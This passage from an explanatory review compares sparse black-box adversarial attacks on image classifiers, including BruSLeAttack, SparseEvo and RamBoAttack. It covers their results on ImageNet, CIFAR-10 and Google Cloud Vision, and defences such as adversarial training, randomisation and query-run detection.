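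The printed formula makes the swaps grow over time, although the text describes a decay from large swaps to small ones. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, where λ₀ is 0.05, it gives about 10% in the first round and 46% in round 10,000. In untargeted attacks, where λ₀ is 0.3, it passes 100% by round 42, which is impossible. The most likely explanation is a missing minus sign. With t^−0.24, the targeted share would fall from 10% to about 0.5%. By round 4,000 it would be 0.7%, close to the 0.8% that Sparse-RS uses at that point in a run of 10,000 queries. If the minus sign is missing, the two attacks swap pixels at similar rates for most of a long run and differ mainly in which pixels they choose.

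### Results against undefended models

Vo and colleagues tested targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pairs, chosen in the same way as for SparseEvo. These are the success rates against ResNet-50 and the vision transformer:

| Pixels changed | Queries | ResNet-50: Sparse-RS | ResNet-50: BruSLeAttack | Transformer: Sparse-RS | Transformer: BruSLeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (about 200) | 4,000 | 49.9% | 57.3% | 21.5% | 26.0% |
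| 0.4% | 10,000 | 79.1% | 82.7% | 45.2% | 49.0% |
| 1.0% (about 500) | 4,000 | 69.3% | 88.6% | 43.1% | 56.8% |
| 1.0% | 10,000 | 94.3% | 97.7% | 74.3% | 86.8% |

With 500 pixels, BruSLeAttack led Sparse-RS by 19 points on ResNet-50 at 4,000 queries and by 3 points at 10,000. The lead narrowed partly because Sparse-RS was already succeeding 94% of the time, leaving little room for a larger lead. On the transformer, where both attacks had more room to improve, BruSLeAttack still led by 12.5 points at 10,000 queries.

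The number of pixels makes more difference. With 200 pixels, BruSLeAttack led Sparse-RS by only 4 to 7 points, even though neither attack was close to a 100% success rate. On ResNet-50, BruSLeAttack needed 6,000 queries to match what Sparse-RS achieved with 10,000 when both could change 500 pixels, but more than 8,000 when they could change only 200.

The comparison at 4,000 queries may favor BruSLeAttack somewhat. Sparse-RS scales its schedule of swap sizes to the total query budget, so at query 4,000, a run planned for 10,000 queries is still making larger swaps than a run planned for 4,000. If the figures for 4,000 queries come from the longer runs, Sparse-RS might have done better with a schedule set for the smaller budget.

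The gap was small in untargeted attacks. With 5,000 queries and 20 changed pixels, BruSLeAttack succeeded on 72.4% of images against ResNet-50, and Sparse-RS on 66.4%. Against the transformer, their success rates were nearly equal, at 46.7% and 46.4%. BruSLeAttack's lead was also modest on smaller images. In 9,000 targeted attempts on CIFAR-10 with ten changed pixels, it succeeded in 42.3% after 100 queries, compared with 36.2% for Sparse-RS. After 500 queries, the rates were 68.2% and 66.3%. In about 60,000 attempts on STL-10, whose photographs are 96 by 96 pixels, BruSLeAttack led by roughly 2 to 5 percentage points.

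In these tests, the transformer was harder to fool than ResNet-50 at every budget and pixel limit, for both targeted and untargeted attacks. SparseEvo's results had been much less consistent. Vo and colleagues suggest that transformers are more robust because they relate distant parts of an image to each other from the earliest layers, so a few altered pixels have less influence. But the white-box attack σ-zero found sparse adversarial examples for both architectures at almost the same rate. The transformer's advantage may therefore be that a black-box search takes longer to find the right pixels.

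They also attacked a ResNet-50 trained partly on pictures with altered textures, which makes a network rely more on shape. This model classifies many kinds of damaged images more accurately than an ordinary ResNet-50, but BruSLeAttack still fooled it in 95.5% of attempts with 500 pixels and 10,000 queries.

### Which parts of the design help?

Vo and colleagues gave Sparse-RS the same kind of fixed random image, so that it no longer had to search for colours. With 500 pixels, its success rate on ResNet-50 fell from 69.3% to 67.3% at 4,000 queries and from 94.3% to 93.8% at 10,000. A smaller search space evidently does little for an attack that still picks pixels at random. Fixing the colours may help BruSLeAttack more because each weight then describes one specific change. If a pixel could turn red in one round and white in another, the record of its past effects would be less informative.

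Another test, on 500 ImageNet pairs, removed the dissimilarity map:

| Pixels changed | Queries | Sparse-RS | BruSLeAttack without the map | Full BruSLeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 9.4% | 8.8% | 12.0% |
| 0.2% | 10,000 | 38.4% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
| 0.6% | 4,000 | 57.6% | 71.6% | 75.6% |
| 0.6% | 10,000 | 92.0% | 94.6% | 94.6% |

With only 100 pixels (0.2%), the whole lead came from the map. With 300 pixels and 4,000 queries, removing the map still left 14 points of the 18-point lead, which most likely came from the weights. This is an inference from the other ablations, since Vo and colleagues report no test with the weights switched off.

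The choice of colours has a large effect, although it can't explain the lead over Sparse-RS, which uses the same eight colours. With ten changed pixels and 500 queries on CIFAR-10, BruSLeAttack succeeded in 68.2% of attempts. Success fell to 55.5% when the random image could contain any colour with equal probability, to 41.5% when it favoured mid-range values, and to 62.7% when a picture of the target class was used instead. Letting the attack choose between two random colours for each pixel reduced success to 60.1%, presumably because the extra choice used up queries.

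Across ten runs with different random images, the overall success rate stayed between 68.1% and 68.7%. Because this rate is an average over thousands of pairs, success on any one pair may still depend on the random image.

### What hiding the scores costs an attacker

In a direct comparison on ImageNet, Vo and colleagues found that BruSLeAttack with 10,000 queries did much better than SparseEvo with 20,000. In the SparseEvo paper, the attack's median on ResNet-50 was 0.76% after 20,000 queries, so it would have succeeded in somewhat more than half of its targeted attempts at a limit of 0.8%. In the BruSLeAttack paper, the newer attack succeeded in 84.3% of attempts at that limit with 4,000 queries and 96.4% with 10,000.

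BruSLeAttack and SparseEvo differ in more than their access to scores, so Vo and colleagues also tested SparseEvo with scores. Their first version replaced its distance-based fitness with the loss, which did not reward using fewer pixels, and it never found an adversarial example that changed less than half of the image. The second version added the random image of extreme colours and a modified way of combining masks. On CIFAR-10 with 500 queries, it succeeded in 68.8% of attempts at a limit of 2% of the pixels, compared with 90.2% for BruSLeAttack. The original, label-only SparseEvo changed a median of 2.5% of the pixels after 2,000 queries, so it succeeded less than half the time at the 2% limit. Scores and extreme colours together therefore allowed a similar search to succeed more often with a quarter of the queries, and BruSLeAttack's design improved the success rate further.

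Comparing SparseEvo with BruSLeAttack overstates how many extra queries an attack needs when the scores are hidden, because SparseEvo also wastes queries. RLGPA, the label-only attack by Zhou and colleagues, wastes fewer and succeeded in 75.5% of targeted attempts on ResNet-50 with 20,000 queries and changes limited to 0.5% of the image. BruSLeAttack reached about the same rate with 4,000 queries at 0.6% and just under 8,000 at 0.4%. Sparse attacks still work when the scores are hidden, but these results suggest that they need roughly three to five times as many queries. The estimate is rough, because the test images differ and Zhou and colleagues count changed colour values instead of pixels.

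### Sparse attacks of 2025 and 2026

BruSLeAttack is still a standard point of comparison. *GreedyPixel* (2025) uses it as the baseline for attacks with no limit on how much a colour may change. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes a defence that disturbs the scores, and describes BruSLeAttack as the state of the art among sparse score-based attacks.

Much of the newer work changes the task or the attacker's access, so its success rates are not directly comparable. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) improves on blind swapping for an attacker who can see the whole model. Its attack, GRS, also swaps pixels and checks the loss, but it uses the gradient to rank candidates. It is stricter about which pixels to remove than which to add, because the gradient is often more reliable for estimating what a changed pixel contributes than what a new one would. BruSLeAttack makes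 a similar distinction without a gradient. It uses its record of failed removals to protect current pixels, and colour differences to help choose new ones.

*Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) addresses attackers who want to avoid repeated queries, so they prepare the changes on their own model and hope these also fool the target. *STROKE* (2026) still queries the target but covers small areas of the picture with structured shapes instead of changing scattered pixels, so it has fewer arrangements to search.

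*SegPAR* (2026) extends label-only sparse attacks to segmentation models, which assign a label to every pixel, for example to separate road from pavement. An earlier attack, RFPAR, tends to concentrate its queries on a few regions that are easy to fool. SegPAR organises the search by class so that it also reaches other parts of the scene.

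## Tests against Google Cloud Vision and against defences

Of the three papers by Vo and colleagues, only BruSLeAttack reports a test on a commercial service, Google Cloud Vision. Google's research credits programme helped fund that work. RamBoAttack cites the image-recognition services of Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon as a reason to study black-box attacks. SparseEvo cites Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition and self-driving cars.

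### Ten images on Google Cloud Vision

Google Cloud Vision takes an image and returns a list of labels with scores. Vo and colleagues ran targeted attacks on ten images, changing about 250 of 50,176 pixels (0.5%) and using at most 5,000 queries per image. BruSLeAttack succeeded on all ten. Sparse-RS, which swaps pixels at random, succeeded on five under the same limits.

| Original label | Label after BruSLeAttack | BruSLeAttack queries | Sparse-RS queries |
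|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | Yellow pepper | 99 | 211 |
| Fire truck | Window | 328 | 395 |
| Mushroom | Landscape | 490 | over 5,000 |
| Yellow lady's slipper | Flowering plant | 899 | 988 |
| Building | Gas | 983 | over 5,000 |
| Car | Window | 1,800 | 4,660 |
| Vehicle | Window | 1,830 | 3,300 |
| Stop sign | Material property | 2,770 | over 5,000 |
| Watch | Jewellery | 2,900 | over 5,000 |
| Reflex camera | Circle | 3,800 | over 5,000 |

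BruSLeAttack needed fewer queries than Sparse-RS on all ten images. On the five where both attacks succeeded, it used about 5,000 queries in total and Sparse-RS used about 9,600. If the attacks were equally good, BruSLeAttack would need fewer queries on all ten images only about once in a thousand such tests, so even this small sample is fair evidence that it is more efficient.

The published accounts of the test differ on some details. The paper's main text says that Sparse-RS failed on four images, and Vo repeats this in the thesis, but the detailed results list five runs as over 5,000 queries, including the stop sign, which the main text omits. Two captions give the sparsity as 0.05%, which would be 25 pixels, and say that BruSLeAttack used fewer than 3,000 queries, although the camera image needed 3,800. The 0.05% is probably a misprint. The project's web page, *Demonstration of BruSLeAttack*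 (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024), gives the figure as 250 pixels, or 0.5%, and shows an eleventh image, a traffic sign that the service labelled "tree" after fewer than 500 queries.

In four of Sparse-RS's five failures, the top label changed, but not to the target. The camera was labelled "gas", for example, and the stop sign "font". These four would have counted as successes in an untargeted attack.

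Also, some of BruSLeAttack's ten results may not be errors. An ImageNet classifier must choose one of 1,000 classes, whereas Google's service describes a picture with several labels that can all be true. A yellow lady's slipper is an orchid, so "flowering plant" is correct. Cars and fire trucks have windows, and many people would call a watch jewellery. In these cases the attack changed which label came first but did not necessarily make the description false. "Yellow pepper" for a flower and "gas" for a building are clearer mistakes.

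Vo and colleagues do not say how they chose the target labels. If they picked labels that the service already listed for the picture, the task was easier than their ImageNet tests, where they chose target classes at random. But the service was also harder to attack than a research model in some ways, because it returns scores for only some labels, the number of labels varies by image, and the scores are not probabilities.

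They also do not explain how they chose the ten images. Even if the choice was random, ten successes out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 74%. The test also covers only one service at one time. It appears in Vo's thesis of June 2023, and Google may have changed the model since, so it is unknown whether the result still holds in 2026.

Small tests are normal in this field, partly because every query costs money. *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI*, by the MIT student research group labsix, describes an earlier targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision. labsix believed it was the first targeted attack on a commercial classifier that reveals only part of its output. According to Vo and colleagues, that work, by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, showed one successful example on Google's service, and a 2019 study by Chuan Guo and colleagues used ten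 attacks. Both used dense attacks. BruSLeAttack's test uses no more images, but it also runs a second attack on the same images, so the query counts can be compared.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to classify them correctly. The developer limits how far these examples may differ from the originals. In l∞ training, no single colour value may change by more than a small amount. l2 training limits the straight-line distance between the original and the altered image, so a few values can change a lot if the rest change little.

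Vo and colleagues tested BruSLeAttack against both kinds of training on ImageNet, and against a defence that adds random noise to each input. They used 500 images that the models had classified correctly, allowed 5,000 queries per image and accepted any wrong label. The figures are the shares of images that each model still classified correctly under attack:

| Pixels changed | Undefended | l∞ training | Random noise | l2 training |
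|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% (20) | 24.0% | 42.2% | 85.0% | 88.4% |
| 0.12% (60) | 2.6% | 18.4% | 61.0% | 73.8% |
| 0.2% (100) | 1.0% | 11.8% | 42.6% | 66.4% |

Differences of a few points in this table should carry little weight, because the paper gives the undefended model's accuracy with 20 changed pixels as 24.0% here and 27.6% elsewhere. The Sparse-RS figures for the same test are identical in both places.

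The gap between l2 and l∞ training is far too large for that to matter. It probably arises because a sparse attack changes a few pixels as much as possible, for example from black to white. Training under an l∞ limit never includes such a change, because every colour value in the training examples stays close to the original. Examples made under an l2 limit can include larger changes to individual pixels.

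The defended models are less accurate when there is no attack. The undefended ResNet-50 classifies 76.15% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 62.42% for the l∞ model and 57.9% for the l2 model. Multiplying these figures by the shares that survive an attack with 100 changed pixels gives a rough overall accuracy under attack of 38% for the l2 model, 7% for the l∞ model and less than 1% for the undefended one. The l2 model is therefore by far the most accurate if someone attacks every image, but without attacks it makes about 18 more mistakes per 100 images than the undefended model.

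On CIFAR-10, Vo and colleagues also tested a model trained under an l1 limit, which restricts the sum of all the changes. With 16 changed pixels and 500 queries, it stayed correct on 55.9% of images, compared with 43.8% for an l2 model, 26.4% for an l∞ model and 0.6% for an undefended one. They suggest that l1 training helps against sparse attacks because a change to a few pixels also has a limited l1 size. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, each changed pixel can add at most 3 to the sum. The models also differ in architecture, so the training limit may not explain all of the difference in accuracy.

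BruSLeAttack had little advantage over Sparse-RS against adversarially trained models. With 100 changed pixels on ImageNet, the l2 model still classified 66.4% of images correctly under BruSLeAttack and 68.4% under Sparse-RS. The difference was less than half a percentage point for the l∞ model.

Adversarial training also weakened RamBoAttack. In Vo and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with 25,000 queries and a distortion limit of 1.0, the attack's success rate was about 99% against an undefended model and 43% against an adversarially trained one. At a limit of 0.3, the rates were about 60% and 10%. RamBoAttack did about as well as Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump here, so its way of escaping local minima gave it no clear advantage. Vo and colleagues point out that the defence weakens as the attacker's distortion limit rises above the one used in training.

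There is less evidence on how SparseEvo performs against defences. Vo and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 model defended by l∞ training, which classified 83.87% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.28% for their undefended model. SparseEvo performed about as well as Pointwise with 200 queries and better with 500, when it also roughly matched the white-box attack PGD0. The test did not include attacks on the undefended model, so the results do not directly measure how much the training helped.

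### Defences that use randomness

Random noise defence, which Zeyu Qin and colleagues published in 2021, adds noise to each input before classification, whereas adversarial training changes the model itself. A person would hardly notice the effect, but it can mislead a score-based attack, which depends on comparing the scores of two very similar images. Even identical images can get different scores, so the attacker may keep a change that did nothing or discard one that helped.

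Against this defence, BruSLeAttack had a 57.4% success rate with 100 changed pixels, compared with 99% when there was no defence. This was also where it most clearly outperformed Sparse-RS, leaving 42.6% of images correctly classified, compared with 56.8% for Sparse-RS. BruSLeAttack may have done better because it records each pixel's effect over many rounds, so a single misleading comparison does less damage.

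Vo and colleagues do not give the noise-protected model's ordinary accuracy, so it is hard to compare how much accuracy is lost to noise and to l2 training. In the thesis, Vo warns that too much noise lowers accuracy, especially if the model was not trained on noisy images. It is also unclear what counts as a success, because a noisy classifier can give the same image different labels on different tries. Vo and colleagues do not report how often their final images fooled the model when sent again.

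A region-based classifier, which Xiaoyu Cao and Neil Gong proposed in 2017, classifies many random variations of the input and returns the most common label. Near the decision boundary, the vote can correct a label that a single classification would get wrong. This makes the boundary hard to locate exactly, which is a problem for Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump because both find it by binary search.

In tests on CIFAR-10, Vo and colleagues found that RamBoAttack reached lower distortion and higher success rates against this defence than the older label-only attacks did. They credit the BlockDescent stage, which needs neither the exact boundary nor a gradient. This explanation fits the method, although RamBoAttack's other stages still use gradient estimates. A provider using the defence must classify every customer's image many times instead of once.

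RamBoAttack also outperformed the Carlini and Wagner attack, a well-known white-box method, against both the region-based classifier and defensive distillation. Distillation is a training method that makes a model's gradients less useful to an attacker, so a white-box attack that follows them can fail even though adversarial examples still exist. RamBoAttack instead estimates gradients from the model's predicted labels, and it was about as effective against distillation as Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump.

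Vo's thesis proposes a defence in which the provider trains several models and picks one or a few at random to answer each query. The attacker then compares scores that may come from different models, so a rise or fall in the score doesn't reliably show whether the last change to the image helped. The defence adds no noise to the image, and each model is accurate by itself, so accuracy on unattacked images should suffer little.

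The method works only if the models' scores differ enough. Vo therefore trains the models together with Stein variational gradient descent, a technique that pushes their parameters apart, and adds a training objective intended to keep each one accurate. Averaging all the models' answers, the usual way of combining them, was only slightly more robust than a single model. Vo reports that random selection from a diverse set protected better than random noise defence, with minimal loss of accuracy. The drawback is having to train and store several models. Vo designed the defence for score-based attacks, on the grounds that label-only attacks are already much harder to carry out.

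*Random Logit Scaling* randomises the model's output by multiplying its raw scores by a random factor before converting them to confidence scores. This preserves the order of the scores, so the predicted label and the model's accuracy stay the same. Its developers tested it against BruSLeAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 200 ImageNet images, with two pixel limits for each dataset, and found it protected better than the other randomised defences they tried. But it would not affect attacks that use only the label, such as RamBoAttack and SparseEvo.

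### Detecting runs of similar queries

A provider can also look for signs of an attack in the queries it receives. *Blacklight* (2020) explains that even the most efficient black-box attacks of the time needed thousands of queries to make one adversarial example, and that nearly all of these were small variations on the same picture. Ordinary customers seldom send so many near-identical images. In the Google Cloud Vision test, each BruSLeAttack query differed from the source image in about 250 pixels, so any two queries in a run shared at least 99% of their pixels.

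A detector stores a compact fingerprint of each recent image and compares each new image's fingerprint with the stored ones. If it finds too many close matches, the provider can reject the queries or suspend the account. The threshold is hard to set because some honest customers also send near-identical images, such as successive frames from a security camera. Even a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce 10,000 false alarms a day on a service that handles ten million images daily.

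*Mind the Gap* (2025) reports tests of GWAD+, a system for detecting attacks. Its first stage reduces each query to a 32 by 32 grid of black and white points, which takes 128 bytes to store, and filters out images that do not look suspicious. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, with a memory of 100 to 1,000 queries, GWAD+ detected between 98.9% and 99.9% of attacks by three methods, even when many harmless images arrived among the attack queries. One of the three was HopSkipJump, which RamBoAttack can use as its first stage. The tests did not include SparseEvo or BruSLeAttack.

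These figures may not hold against an attacker who adapts to the detector. Researchers have used adaptive attacks to defeat several detectors that had seemed secure. Some researchers claim that newer systems have reduced the success rate of a leading adaptive attack to zero, but such a strong claim needs independent testing.

It is unclear how much of this protection commercial services use. Vo and colleagues sent about 50,000 queries to Google Cloud Vision in 20 runs, ten with each attack, and mention no blocked requests. This was one research project in or before 2023, so it is weak evidence about the service's current defences.

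### The case for publishing the attacks

Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe present their attacks as both a warning and a way to test models. In the SparseEvo paper, they write that label-only attacks "raise new questions regarding the safety of deployed systems", and argue that an attack that needs few queries lets providers test their models at scale before deployment. In the published record of the BruSLeAttack paper, they say that their work makes it faster to evaluate vulnerabilities and should make people more vigilant about deployed systems.

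The RamBoAttack experiments took more than 1,800 hours on two graphics processors, including 281 hours for the tests on defended models. An attack that needs half as many queries would roughly halve the time such an evaluation takes, or let the tester cover twice as many images in the same time.

A developer who has the model's weights can run stronger tests with white-box attacks such as σ-zero, but black-box attacks are still useful as a second check. They can do better than a white-box attack against a defence that hides the model's gradients, as RamBoAttack did against defensive distillation. They can also test a complete service, including any noise or filtering around the model, and an outside auditor can run them without the weights.

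Vo and colleagues also suggest returning only the top label and withholding the scores. This would stop BruSLeAttack in its published form, but not the two label-only attacks. It would also inconvenience customers, many of whom use the scores to decide which results a person should check.
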